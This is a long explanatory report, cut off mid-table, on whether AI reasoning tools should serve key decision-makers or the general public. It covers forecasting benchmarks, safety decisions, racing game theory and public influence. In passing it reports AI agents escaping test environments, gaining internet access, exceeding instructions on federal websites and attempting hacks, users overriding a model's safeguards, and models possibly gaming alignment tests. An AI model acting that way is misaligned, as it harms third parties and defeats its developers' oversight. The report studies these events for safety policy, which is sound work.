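# Targeting AI reasoning tools at key decision-makers or at the general public

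## What AI reasoning tools are and who might use them

An AI reasoning tool is an artificial intelligence system built to improve its user's judgement about what is true, what is likely to happen or what to do. Ordinary chatbots already do some of this. A small group of researchers and funders wants more specialised tools soon because they expect better judgement to lower catastrophic risk, the chance of an outcome that kills a large share of humanity or permanently removes humanity's control over its future.

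Whoever pays for such a tool has to decide whom it is for. Suppose a funder has a working prototype that makes forecasts and writes briefings, and a fixed budget that can afford only one of two options. The first is to put the prototype into a few dozen offices, belonging to executives at the companies that build the most capable AI models, officials who regulate those companies, and AI safety researchers. Most of the money would go on fitting the tool to each office's documents and security rules, and on sitting with people while they learn to use it. The second is to run a public version for millions of people. Hardly any of them will ever decide anything about AI development on their own, but together they elect governments and buy the companies' products.

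### Six kinds of tool

Most of the designs come from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They are sketches of software that people could build with current or near-term models. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) warns that the most sensible versions could look quite different.

Some AI reasoning tools would make forecasts on request. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes one in which a user types a question in plain words, such as how good British AI will be in two years. An answer to that question would be too vague to score, so the system rewrites it as several questions with checkable answers, such as whether a British company will have a model in the top ten of a named ranking by a given date. For each of these, it looks up how often similar things have happened before, searches for recent information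 and estimates a probability. The user gets the probabilities and a note on how the rewritten questions differ from the one they had in mind.

Scenario planning starts from a proposed action. A regulator might describe the state of the industry and a plan to require outside safety tests before any new model goes on sale. Language models then play the companies and governments involved, while another model acts as game master and decides the effects of their moves. The simulation runs hundreds of times. The regulator gets a summary of the common outcomes and of the points where a small change swung the result, and can query it with further "what if" questions. An outcome that occurs in 60 of 100 runs does not necessarily have a 60% chance of happening, because any bias in the game master affects every run. Forethought also acknowledges that nobody can check a scenario about a future year,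 such as 2030, until that year arrives.

The same series covers automated analysis of public sources, which intelligence analysts call open-source intelligence. The system takes a news story or public statement, such as a company's announcement that it will delay a product, and compares it with a database of financial disclosures, organisational structures and past behaviour. It then returns about a page on the company's likely incentives, with rival explanations and the evidence for each. It works least well when the important facts are private, which is often when people most want the analysis.

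Fact-checking and source-tracing tools annotate a text. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a button for asking "does the paper actually say that?" A legislative aide reading a lobbyist's memo could press it beside a citation to see the memo's claim next to the cited passage. A fuller version would split the memo into individual claims, trace each one through its citations to the original data, and flag circular citations and conflicts of interest.

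The cost of these checks per reader depends on how many people share the result. Forethought roughly estimated that an AI-written note correcting a social media post would cost one to ten cents, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers. At late-2025 prices, marking up everything one person reads would cost at least a dollar per hour of reading, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars. So some tools are cheap to offer the public when many people read the same thing, but a personal version makes financial sense mainly for people whose reading has high stakes.

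The last two tools help with the user's own decisions. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) outlines a briefing tool. The user describes a choice and gives the system access to relevant email and documents. The system looks for precedents, works out who cares about the outcome and how much power they have, and tests the options for weak points. It returns a short brief with the best options, their trade-offs and a confidence level for each point, and the user can expand any part.

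A background assistant, which Forethought calls a "guardian angel", offers advice without being asked. It monitors the user's mail, chats, documents and calendar, and most of the time it shows nothing. When it detects a choice the user may regret, it shows a short warning and some alternatives, such as rewriting the message, waiting a day or asking a colleague to look. A modest first version would flag angry emails before the user sends them. Such an assistant has to be very reliable, since people will switch off one that interrupts them for no reason.

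Dedicated AI reasoning tools may have no advantage over chatbots, which already answer questions, summarise documents and give advice. Forethought includes "nothing" in its list of the possible advantages. If that is right, it makes sense to press chatbot makers to improve their existing products, and the funder would have to decide whose needs those products should serve first.

### Two audiences and the people between them

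The key decision-makers are the leaders of frontier AI companies (those developing the most capable systems), the ministers, officials and regulators who oversee them, and AI safety researchers. The researchers have no authority over the others, but their work does much to determine which safety methods are available to adopt. The general public is everyone else, and it influences AI through votes, purchases, jobs and civic groups.

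Intermediaries such as journalists, legislative staff, academics and lawyers pass judgements on to leaders or to the public. They matter to the funder because a tool can influence people who never use it. A minister may read only a two-page note, whose quality depends on the aide who wrote it and the tools the aide used. A newspaper reader may learn of a forecast from an article. Forethought expected the first heavy users of its fact-checking tools to be intermediaries, including policy analysts, journalists and researchers who review papers. For forecasting, scenario planning and public-source analysis, it expected the main users to be governments, companies and other organisations, with most of the early benefit to the public coming through them.

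### Where the idea came from

People in this field often speak of "AI for epistemics", where epistemics means the ways people come to know things. Lukas Finnveden made the case for it in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (August 2024). The essay traces most of the risk of an AI takeover to avoidable mistakes by powerful people, and it separates two lines of work. One makes AI systems better at finding the truth, relative to their other abilities. The other helps their findings spread and earn the right amount of trust. The essay considers both key decision-makers and the general public. Finnveden wanted to impress frontier AI companies and governments with what AI advice could do, so that they would invest in it early, and also thought it "probably great" for the same abilities to become widely available quickly.

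In March 2025, Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* called for more people to work on these tools. It argued that markets would eventually produce most useful applications, but that well-chosen work could bring some of them forward by months or even years. When AI is improving fast, a few months can determine whether a protective tool arrives before or after the danger it is meant to address. The paper suggested that around 30% of the people working on existential risk should already be focusing on such tools.

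That summer the Future of Life Foundation funded a first batch of projects through its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, which ran for 12 weeks, from July 14 to October 3. The fellowship offered researchers and builders stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 to develop pilot tools, and a chance to present them to funders at the end. In its announcement, the foundation worried that leaders "may be disoriented" by fast change, and also hoped for tools that would help everyone keep track of events. It did not choose between the two audiences, and there is little need to in a 12-week pilot. Forethought's design sketches followed, and the series overview appeared in February 2026.

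The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours is more cautious. Its *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* recommends that perhaps a few hundred more people enter the field for now, because the field is immature, has few jobs and could do harm as well as good. Much of the disagreement over how many people should enter is about which tools would be built anyway. Traders will pay for good financial forecasts, so someone will build tools to make them. 80,000 Hours would direct people to tools that would earn far less, such as those for forecasting whether a safety policy will work or for reasoning about ethics. It also doubts that waiting is safe, since tools that arrive after AI reaches human level in every domain may come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

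### How good the tools already are

When Finnveden's essay came out, the obvious worry was that the tools would not be good enough for anybody. According to Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, the quality of the underlying models was the main obstacle two years ago, but many useful tools could now run on existing models. The main obstacles now are too little effort to build the tools and, increasingly, too few people who use and trust them. Model quality still limits how good the best tools can get. The firmest evidence that existing models can support useful tools comes from forecasting, because events eventually show who was right.

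One thing to check in a forecaster is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen:

- A forecaster gives each of 100 events a 70% chance, and about 70 of them happen: well calibrated.
- Only 50 of them happen: overconfident.

Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Scott Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, points out that a perfect record of correct predictions also means little if the questions are about whether the sun will rise, so the only real test is to compare forecasters on the same questions.

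The forecasting platform Metaculus has run that test since 2024. Its staff publish questions about politics, business, technology and other subjects before anyone knows the answers. Typical examples, according to Metaculus, are how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026 and whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15. Software developers enter bots, which research the questions and submit probabilities. Ten professional forecasters, called Pros, answer a subset of the same questions, and the bots cannot see their answers. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer, so that no bot is chosen because it was lucky on the shared questions. It then combines each group's forecasts into a team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and scores the two teams against each other.

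For the summer 2026 round, which opened on May 18, Metaculus offered $50,000 in prizes and planned 300 to 500 questions. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the Pros won by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The Pros had won by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. For scale, the best of the ten Pros in the spring round outscored the worst by about seven points per question.

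The teams may not be equal, since there were too few shared questions to rule out a modest lead for either side. In the summer, four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot. The result also applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points per question below the Pros, so a funder who picked a forecasting bot without checking its record could easily end up with a poor one.

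The spring 2026 results also suggest that extra engineering on top of a general model now improves accuracy, at least in forecasting. Metaculus enters its own bots, which run standard models with one shared prompt and a news search. At least one of them had reached the top ten in every earlier round, but in spring none did, and only one made the top twenty.

Other comparisons support the same conclusion but are more disputed. In July 2026 Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, from a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the human scores dated from July 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone. The objection is fair, but it does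 not apply to the Metaculus result, where people and bots answered the same questions in the same season and the people's forecasts were pooled. Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, withdrew an earlier judgement that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, though de Neufville now works with a company that makes an AI forecaster. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus synthesis from May, had already rated bots above the public.

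Neither the bots nor the Pros have much of a track record on questions such as whether a new safety method will still work on a model ten times as capable. Unlike questions about Tesla's deliveries, these have no long history to extrapolate from and no answer published within months. Forethought notes that current models often fail to recognise when a question lies outside what they know, and that past frequencies help least on some of the questions that matter most.

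## Finding the decisions and the people that matter most

A funder who wants to lower catastrophic risk can start with a catastrophe and work backwards to the decisions that led to it. Suppose an AI system escapes its developer's control and people never regain it. Somebody trained a system capable of that, somebody trusted a safety test result that was reassuring but wrong, and somebody gave the system access to staff, customers or the internet. When warning signs appeared, nobody with the authority to stop the system did so in time. A fairly small number of people make these choices.

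A better reasoning tool helps only if its user can change the outcome, would choose differently with accurate beliefs, and could reach those beliefs with the time and information available. An engineer who sees danger in a training run but cannot halt it does not meet the first condition, though the engineer's memo may persuade a manager who can.

This exercise yields five kinds of decision. The head counts and times below, except for the 30-minute figure, are rough guesses for a single company or government.

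| Decision | Who decides | How many people | Time to decide | What outsiders cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a more capable model | Chief executive, heads of research, board | 5–20 | Weeks to months | Unreleased models, research results, computing plans |
| Pause a training run | Safety, security and research staff; leaders for a long pause | 10–50 | 30 minutes for an unexplained alert at OpenAI; days for a long pause | Monitoring logs, the model's behaviour in training |
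| Release a model to staff or customers | Company leaders, on the advice of safety staff; sometimes officials | 10–30 | Days to weeks | Full test results, known weaknesses |
| Restrict a model already in use | Ministers and a few aides | 5–15 | Hours to days | Intelligence, private warnings from companies |
| Trust a safety result | Safety researchers and outside evaluators, then leaders | Dozens to a few hundred | Weeks | Raw data, failed tests, redacted evidence |

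The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives a small group most of the say over safeguards. Senior staff recommend them, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. The US government now has some influence over releases too. An executive order of June 2, 2026 disclaimed any mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress argues that the administration's later actions amount to a licensing system. A small group is also behind those actions. That June, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) named about half a dozen officials shaping AI policy and reported that two of them, the Treasury secretary and the national cyber director, were at odds.

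The time available limits what a tool can do. Fortune (2026) reported that under OpenAI's new procedures, staff who receive an alert about a training run must pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A tool could summarise the logs in that time, but a scenario exercise has to come earlier, when staff decide which alerts to treat as serious.

### Four decisions from 2026

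OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in late September and resumed on October 1. It later explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a research model had gained limited internet access. The company had already had a serious warning in July, when OpenAI models escaped their test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, an AI startup, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI then stopped one kind of training for two weeks. Its largest planned run was still on hold when the company published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* in August.

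OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access. Insiders could probably have made that change after July, so better judgement might have prevented the September incident. A scenario tool could have helped by prompting them to check which other runs had a route to the internet. Outsiders had much less chance to help. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported the pause a day after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. Outsiders do sometimes spot trouble once it reaches public systems. The same article reports that Transluce, an AI evaluator, found that agents, apparently OpenAI's, had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website.

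Also in September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Insiders had the evidence and acted on it, and it is hard to see what better judgement would have added. The harder decision came in November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and somebody had to judge whether it was really safer or only better at passing the tests. Most outsiders could judge that only from what OpenAI published.

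Outsiders could contribute more in June, when the US Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials had heard that users could override Fable 5's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Amazon had taken concerns about Anthropic to the Treasury secretary, who does not oversee AI testing. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the order of June 12 barred foreign nationals from both models, Anthropic suspended the models for everybody a day later, and the department lifted its restrictions on June 30.

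The main technical question was whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic said other models on the market could already do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. They could answer the question without Anthropic's secrets by comparing products already in use. An official with a good tool could have run that comparison, or found the right experts to ask, before anyone signed the order.

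That might not have changed the decision. Gizmodo notes that the department's letter to Anthropic cited the risk of use by foreign military intelligence and did not mention cybersecurity. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court. If other motives drove the order, a better technical answer would have made no difference. The order may also have been reasonable even though it was reversed, since a short halt can be sensible while officials check an alarming report. But these officials were poorly equipped to check it quickly. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes how the administration had discarded policies designed to reveal such risks.

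In the last case, Anthropic told the public in its August risk report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at roughly a doubling in the pace of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in the private version that the true figure might exceed two, and that METR calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied 1.97.

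In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. On November 10 Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models. Better judgement by insiders could have produced a plainer warning in August, but the warning eventually came from outsiders to whom Anthropic had given access.

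Everyone else must largely trust METR's account. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. Evaluators' own access also varies. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing.

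Missing information can lead even a careful outsider to the wrong answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there had been one jump in ability and no lasting change in pace. Data from unreleased models rule that out. SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) that in August Anthropic had an unreleased model more capable than anything it sold. A tool could help a member of the public work through the 186-page August risk report, but not recover what Anthropic left out. For decisions inside companies, this favours giving tools to insiders and to evaluators with access to unpublished information.

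### The argument from unforced errors

In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden gives a high estimate of how much catastrophic risk better judgement could remove. His estimate depends on the idea of an unforced error, a harmful choice that the chooser would not have made with accurate beliefs.

Finnveden argues that hardly any powerful people want AI to take over, but many underestimate the chance that it will. He thinks a takeover would most likely result from a series of choices that those people would have rejected had they understood the danger. His own probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. He makes the same argument about human extinction, since very few powerful people want it and the rest could probably stop them.

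This is one author's subjective estimate, and it does not settle which audience to serve. The premise is about powerful people, but the halving depends on what "people" believe, which could include the general public. A world in which voters, journalists and employees all judged the risk accurately would be very different from one in which only chief executives did.

Learning that people will have accurate beliefs is also different from giving them those beliefs, because a society that judges AI risk well probably has competent regulators and candid companies too, and they may account for some of the halving. No tool will make everybody well calibrated, either. If risk fell linearly from 20% to 10% as beliefs improved, a tool that got people a tenth of the way would reduce it to 19%, which would still be an enormous benefit for a piece of software.

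Finnveden wants to demonstrate the tools to frontier AI companies and governments early, partly because their decisions will be especially important when AI becomes able to do most human work. They will also get the most capable models before anyone else, so they could improve the tools fastest if they already understood their value. He adds that people may be more willing to support a new way of finding the truth before they know whether it will contradict them. A chief executive who has relied on a forecasting tool for a year of product launches will find it awkward to dismiss its prediction that the next model's safeguards will fail.

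He was unsure how well this would work. Leaders may judge AI advice by their general impression of how clever the models are, regardless of what a demonstration shows. He also guessed, without much confidence, that builders should improve their tools elsewhere before taking them to governments, because governments are harder to work with.

### When leaders see the danger and race anyway

The strongest reason to doubt Finnveden's estimate is that leaders may understand the danger and carry on because their rivals will. By September 2026 the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown, as Condon reported, and both companies have released more capable models since. President Trump ruled out "putting on brakes" and cited the US lead over China. He also believes that fears about AI are overblown, so his position may reflect both ignorance and rivalry. OpenAI's pauses show that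 a company will stop on its own for a week or two, but they are weak evidence that one would stop for a year.

An example with invented numbers shows when accurate beliefs are enough. Companies A and B can each race to build the next model or slow down to test it properly. Each earns 6 if both slow down and 5 if both race. If only one races, it earns 9 and the other earns 2. Each company that races adds to the probability of a catastrophe, in which both would lose 100. The table shows A's earnings minus its expected loss. The same numbers apply to B with the roles swapped.

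| A's choice | B's choice | Each racer adds 1% | Each racer adds 5% | Each racer adds 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Slow down | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Race | Slow down | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Slow down | Race | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Race | Race | 3 | −5 | 1 |

Suppose both companies believe the figure is 1%. A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 8 rather than 6 if B slows down, and 3 rather than 1 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race.

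If the true figure is 5%, they are making an avoidable mistake. A company that learns the truth will slow down whatever its rival does, since 6 is better than 4 and −3 is better than −5. An accurate forecast therefore solves the problem if the two chief executives believe it.

If the true figure is 2%, the companies have still underestimated the danger by half, but correcting them doesn't change what they do. Each company still does better by racing, getting 7 rather than 6 if the other slows down and 1 rather than 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and end up with 1 each, although they could have had 6 each by slowing down together. Racing earns a company an extra 3 before counting the added risk, so learning the true risk changes its choice only if its own racing adds more than three percentage points.

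The loss of 100 counts only the harm to each company. A catastrophe would do far more harm to everyone else, and a leader who fully counted that harm would slow down at 2% as well. Law and public pressure can push leaders toward counting it, but a more accurate forecast alone cannot.

Supporters of AI reasoning tools reply that related tools can help when accurate beliefs are not enough. 80,000 Hours cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that leaders often go to war even when a less damaging settlement exists, because they have trouble sharing information or making commitments the other side can rely on. Forethought proposes negotiation tools that use each side's private information, without revealing it, to look for terms both would accept. It also proposes AI systems that would check whether the parties keep their promises, as arms inspectors do, and could be trusted not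 to leak what they learn.

In the 2% case, suppose A and B agree to slow down. A company that secretly races gets 7 instead of 6, a gain of 1. If the penalty for cheating is 4 and the chance of detection is 20%, the expected penalty is 0.8, less than the gain, so the company does better by cheating. If a verification tool raises the chance of detection to 50%, the expected penalty becomes 2, and both companies do better by keeping the agreement.

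Such a tool could help where a company redacts evidence, as Anthropic did. An AI inspector could read all the evidence, report only whether the company had crossed an agreed threshold, and delete the rest. This would reassure rivals without revealing trade secrets, but they would first have to trust the inspector, which is difficult if it runs on a model made by one of the companies under inspection. Forethought also warns that some coordination tools could help a small group take and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could make threats more effective.

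In practice, ignorance and incentives are hard to separate. Finnveden acknowledges that politics and self-interest distort what people believe. A leader with billions of dollars at stake in the next model has a motive to doubt any forecast that favours delay. Accurate beliefs can even make a race worse, if a leader learns that a rival is closer than expected.

### Which errors safety researchers make

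AI safety researchers already worry about catastrophe, so a tool that persuades them to would achieve little. But they make other mistakes, and METR's November assessment showed that some of them had underestimated how much AI progress would speed up. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Davidson (2026) also found the effect of AI on research much larger than expected in *Updates from METR report*.

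Such mistakes matter because researchers choose projects partly by how much time they think is left. They may waste three years of work on a safety method if the systems it was meant for arrive after one year.

A tool might have reduced this error, even without the private evidence. Mowshowitz argues that people inside the companies had been warning about the pace for some time, and that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times six weeks before METR's assessment. A forecasting tool could record how accurate such statements turned out to be and weight new ones accordingly. That would help researchers who had dismissed them as hype, but the tool would also have to allow for companies' interest in sounding impressive.

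Researchers also have to work out how much extra labour a speed-up in AI progress implies. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that progress depends on both computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, doubling the overall pace means finding better methods roughly two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these two matter equally, the labour needed grows with the square of the speed-up in finding methods, so it would take roughly four to nine times as much.

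The answer depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments are equally important. If labour counts for 70% and experiments for 30%, the same formula gives a factor of only about three to five. A scenario tool could test many such assumptions and show the researcher which ones affect the answer most.

A safety argument can also leave something out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February risk report had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. A tool that looks for gaps in a draft might have caught that before publication. The drafters already have the private evidence, and if they fix the mistake in time, it never reaches the leaders who rely on the report.

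## How public judgement changes what leaders do

The public can change leaders' incentives to halt a training run, though even a member of the public who judges AI risk accurately cannot halt one directly. A chief executive who races because it is more profitable may slow down if the law penalises racing or the best engineers threaten to leave. Public pressure matters most when leaders already know the danger and race anyway.

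Public pressure usually works too slowly to affect a decision a company makes in 30 minutes or even a few weeks. It mainly affects which rules are in force when the company decides and who holds office.

### Elections and legislation

The route through Congress has many steps. Voters have to care enough about AI for it to affect how they vote. The members they elect have to agree on a bill and pass it in both chambers, the president has to sign it, and then an agency has to write rules and enforce them.

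This has gone as far as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23, 2026. The bill would permanently ban AI that exceeds human abilities across domains or could destroy humanity. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then submit plans before building a system and get approval before releasing it. Penalties could reach 20 years in prison, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

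The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September and has not moved since, according to Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Sanders plans to bring the bill back in January. He is also due to chair the Senate's health and labour committee, which will let him hold hearings. Curi (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency*, notes that other progressives, such as Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, support similar proposals.

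For the next two years, a presidential veto is the most likely obstacle to turning public support for AI controls into law. President Trump opposes such controls, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, including many Republicans. Democrats may also be divided, and a new majority can easily hold hearings without passing anything.

Industry money could block the public's influence at an earlier stage, by keeping supporters of regulation out of office. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) tracked spending by AI super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Bot Mutiny's summary of that analysis, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), reports that the two leading networks spent $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written a state AI bill. Bores lost the primary but thought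 the spending had drawn attention to AI.

The industry did worse in November. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with results by the next morning. That may reflect crypto's choices more than AI's, because only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

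### Evidence that opinion moves policy

The best-known reason to doubt the public's influence is *Testing Theories of American Politics*, a study of American policy by Gilens and Page (2014). They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a particular policy change. For each question, they separately estimated support among people in the middle and near the top of the income distribution, recorded which side the main interest groups took, and checked whether the change happened within four years.

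A change happened about 18% of the time when only 20% of affluent people favoured it, and about 45% of the time when 80% did. Support among average citizens made almost no difference once the analysis accounted for the preferences of affluent people and interest groups. The system also tended towards inaction, so even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

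Critics accept much of the data but dispute what it means. Affluent people and average citizens usually want the same things, so each group's influence is hard to estimate separately. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. On those, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. In a later reply, which Election Law Blog republished, Gilens and Page called some of the criticism sensible but stood by their finding that less well-off Americans have essentially no influence.

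Neither side's result applies straightforwardly to AI. Economic elites are unusually divided on it. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for a slowdown, while AI super PACs campaign against candidates who want regulation. Public opinion may have more influence when elites disagree. But an AI law would be a large change to the status quo, and such proposals usually fail even when a large majority supports them.

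Studies like this can only compare policies that differ in many ways. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson instead ran an experiment. In 2008, before a special session of the New Mexico legislature, they asked 10,690 residents what they thought of the governor's spending plans. They then gave a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents. Coppock (2015), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed the votes and found evidence that legislators had shared the results with one another. A simple comparison understates the effect when the comparison group also learns the results. With this sharing taken into account, the total effect appears to be twice as large as first reported.

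That is encouraging for anyone who wants a tool to summarise public opinion for politicians. But in another field experiment, reported in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, Kalla (2018) found that most state legislators do not care to learn what the public thinks. In experiments published later, Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 legislators to look at a dashboard of their constituents' views. Only 11% did so, and they were no better at judging those views afterwards.

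Timing may explain the difference. The New Mexico legislators received a result about proposals they were about to vote on, whereas the dashboard covered many issues and required a visit. If so, a short note to an aide before a vote would have more effect than a website. The New Mexico experiment also concerned state spending, on which legislators may have had no strong view. A senator under pressure from a president and a large industry has more reasons to ignore a survey.

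Leaders also influence public opinion. In Broockman and Butler's *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, state legislators sent constituents letters with randomly assigned content. Some letters stated the legislator's position on an issue, with or without detailed arguments. Constituents often moved towards the legislator's view even when the letter gave little justification. So when public opinion and policy match, it may be because politicians changed the public's views.

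Public opinion also reacts to policy. When the government spends more on something, fewer people want it to spend more still, a pattern Wlezien compared to a thermostat. During the Reagan arms build-up, for instance, support for higher defence spending fell sharply from its 1980 peak. If opinion on AI regulation follows the same pattern, a weak law could satisfy enough voters to remove the pressure for a stronger one. Those who want strict rules would then have reason to get the details of the first law right.

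### Customers, employees and courts

Customers can act faster than voters, but they are poorly placed to judge safety. Someone who uses a chatbot to write letters can tell whether the letters are good, but not whether the company's next model might escape its test environment. A customer who switches to a safer company bears the full cost of switching but shares the benefit of lower risk with everyone. The most likely point of failure is that customers know which company is safer but don't care enough to pay for it. Large business customers are more promising because they can write safety conditions into a contract.

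Employees are fewer, know more and are harder to replace. In 2018 thousands of Google staff signed a letter against the company's work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed. He was back within days. The episode shows how powerful staff can be, but they used their power against the board meant to oversee the company. They also had shares whose value depended on the outcome.

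Some employees of leading AI companies now push for restraint. Cappelletti reported that those endorsing the superintelligence bill include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI's Safety Systems team and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer. A few signatures do a company little harm. If this pressure fails, the most likely reason is that worried employees leave one at a time and less worried colleagues take over their work.

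Courts can stop a company or an official quickly, but only if somebody brings a case and a law supports it. It is hard to tell whether judges also heed public opinion, because they live through the same events as everyone else and may change their minds for the same reasons. Lee Epstein and Andrew Martin subtitled their 2010 paper on the US Supreme Court and public opinion "Possibly Yes (But We're Not Sure Why)". For AI, the main obstacle is probably the lack of a clear statute, since even a sympathetic judge cannot enforce a safety standard that no legislature has written.

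### Common knowledge

People often hold back from acting because they do not know what others think. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Forethought expects AI reasoning tools to have effects through common knowledge. For example, it expects people to be harder to mislead about an event if many of them have similar analyses of it.

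Suppose 50 engineers at a company all believe that a planned training run is dangerous. The company could replace five who refused to work on it, but not 30. Each engineer would refuse if at least 29 others did, but guesses that only about ten colleagues are worried, so nobody refuses. A better forecast of the danger would not lead anyone to refuse, because they all believe in the danger already. They need to learn how many of their colleagues agree.

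Suppose the company announces at a staff meeting that, in an anonymous survey, all 50 said they think the run is dangerous. Everyone hears the result and sees the others hear it. Some may still doubt that their worried colleagues would refuse. A pledge that takes effect only once 30 people have signed would address this doubt, because nobody who signs risks acting alone. In the OpenAI case, staff could watch the number of signatures grow from about 500 to more than 700 within roughly a day.

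If a million people privately ask a chatbot about AI risk and get the same answer, each of them knows it, but none can tell how many others do. A public tool would come closer to creating common knowledge if it showed everyone the same forecast and how many people had read it. The most likely obstacle is a lack of trust in a shared source. If one party's voters rely on the forecast and the other's dismiss it, each side learns mainly that the other disagrees. Common knowledge can also discourage action when worried people discover that they are in a small minority.

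### The argument about power grabs

The danger discussed so far is a company taking too much risk, but a leader or small group could also use AI to take lasting control of a country. A short forum post, *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, argues that an informed public would make this harder. Its author wrote it in half an hour as a deliberately optimistic case, expecting others to argue the opposite.

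The post draws on a list of four ways in which governments have eroded democracy:

| Route | Examples in the post | Would an informed public block it? |
|---|---|---|
| A strong party takes over the legislature | India, Turkey, Hungary | Usually, since the party needs a majority |
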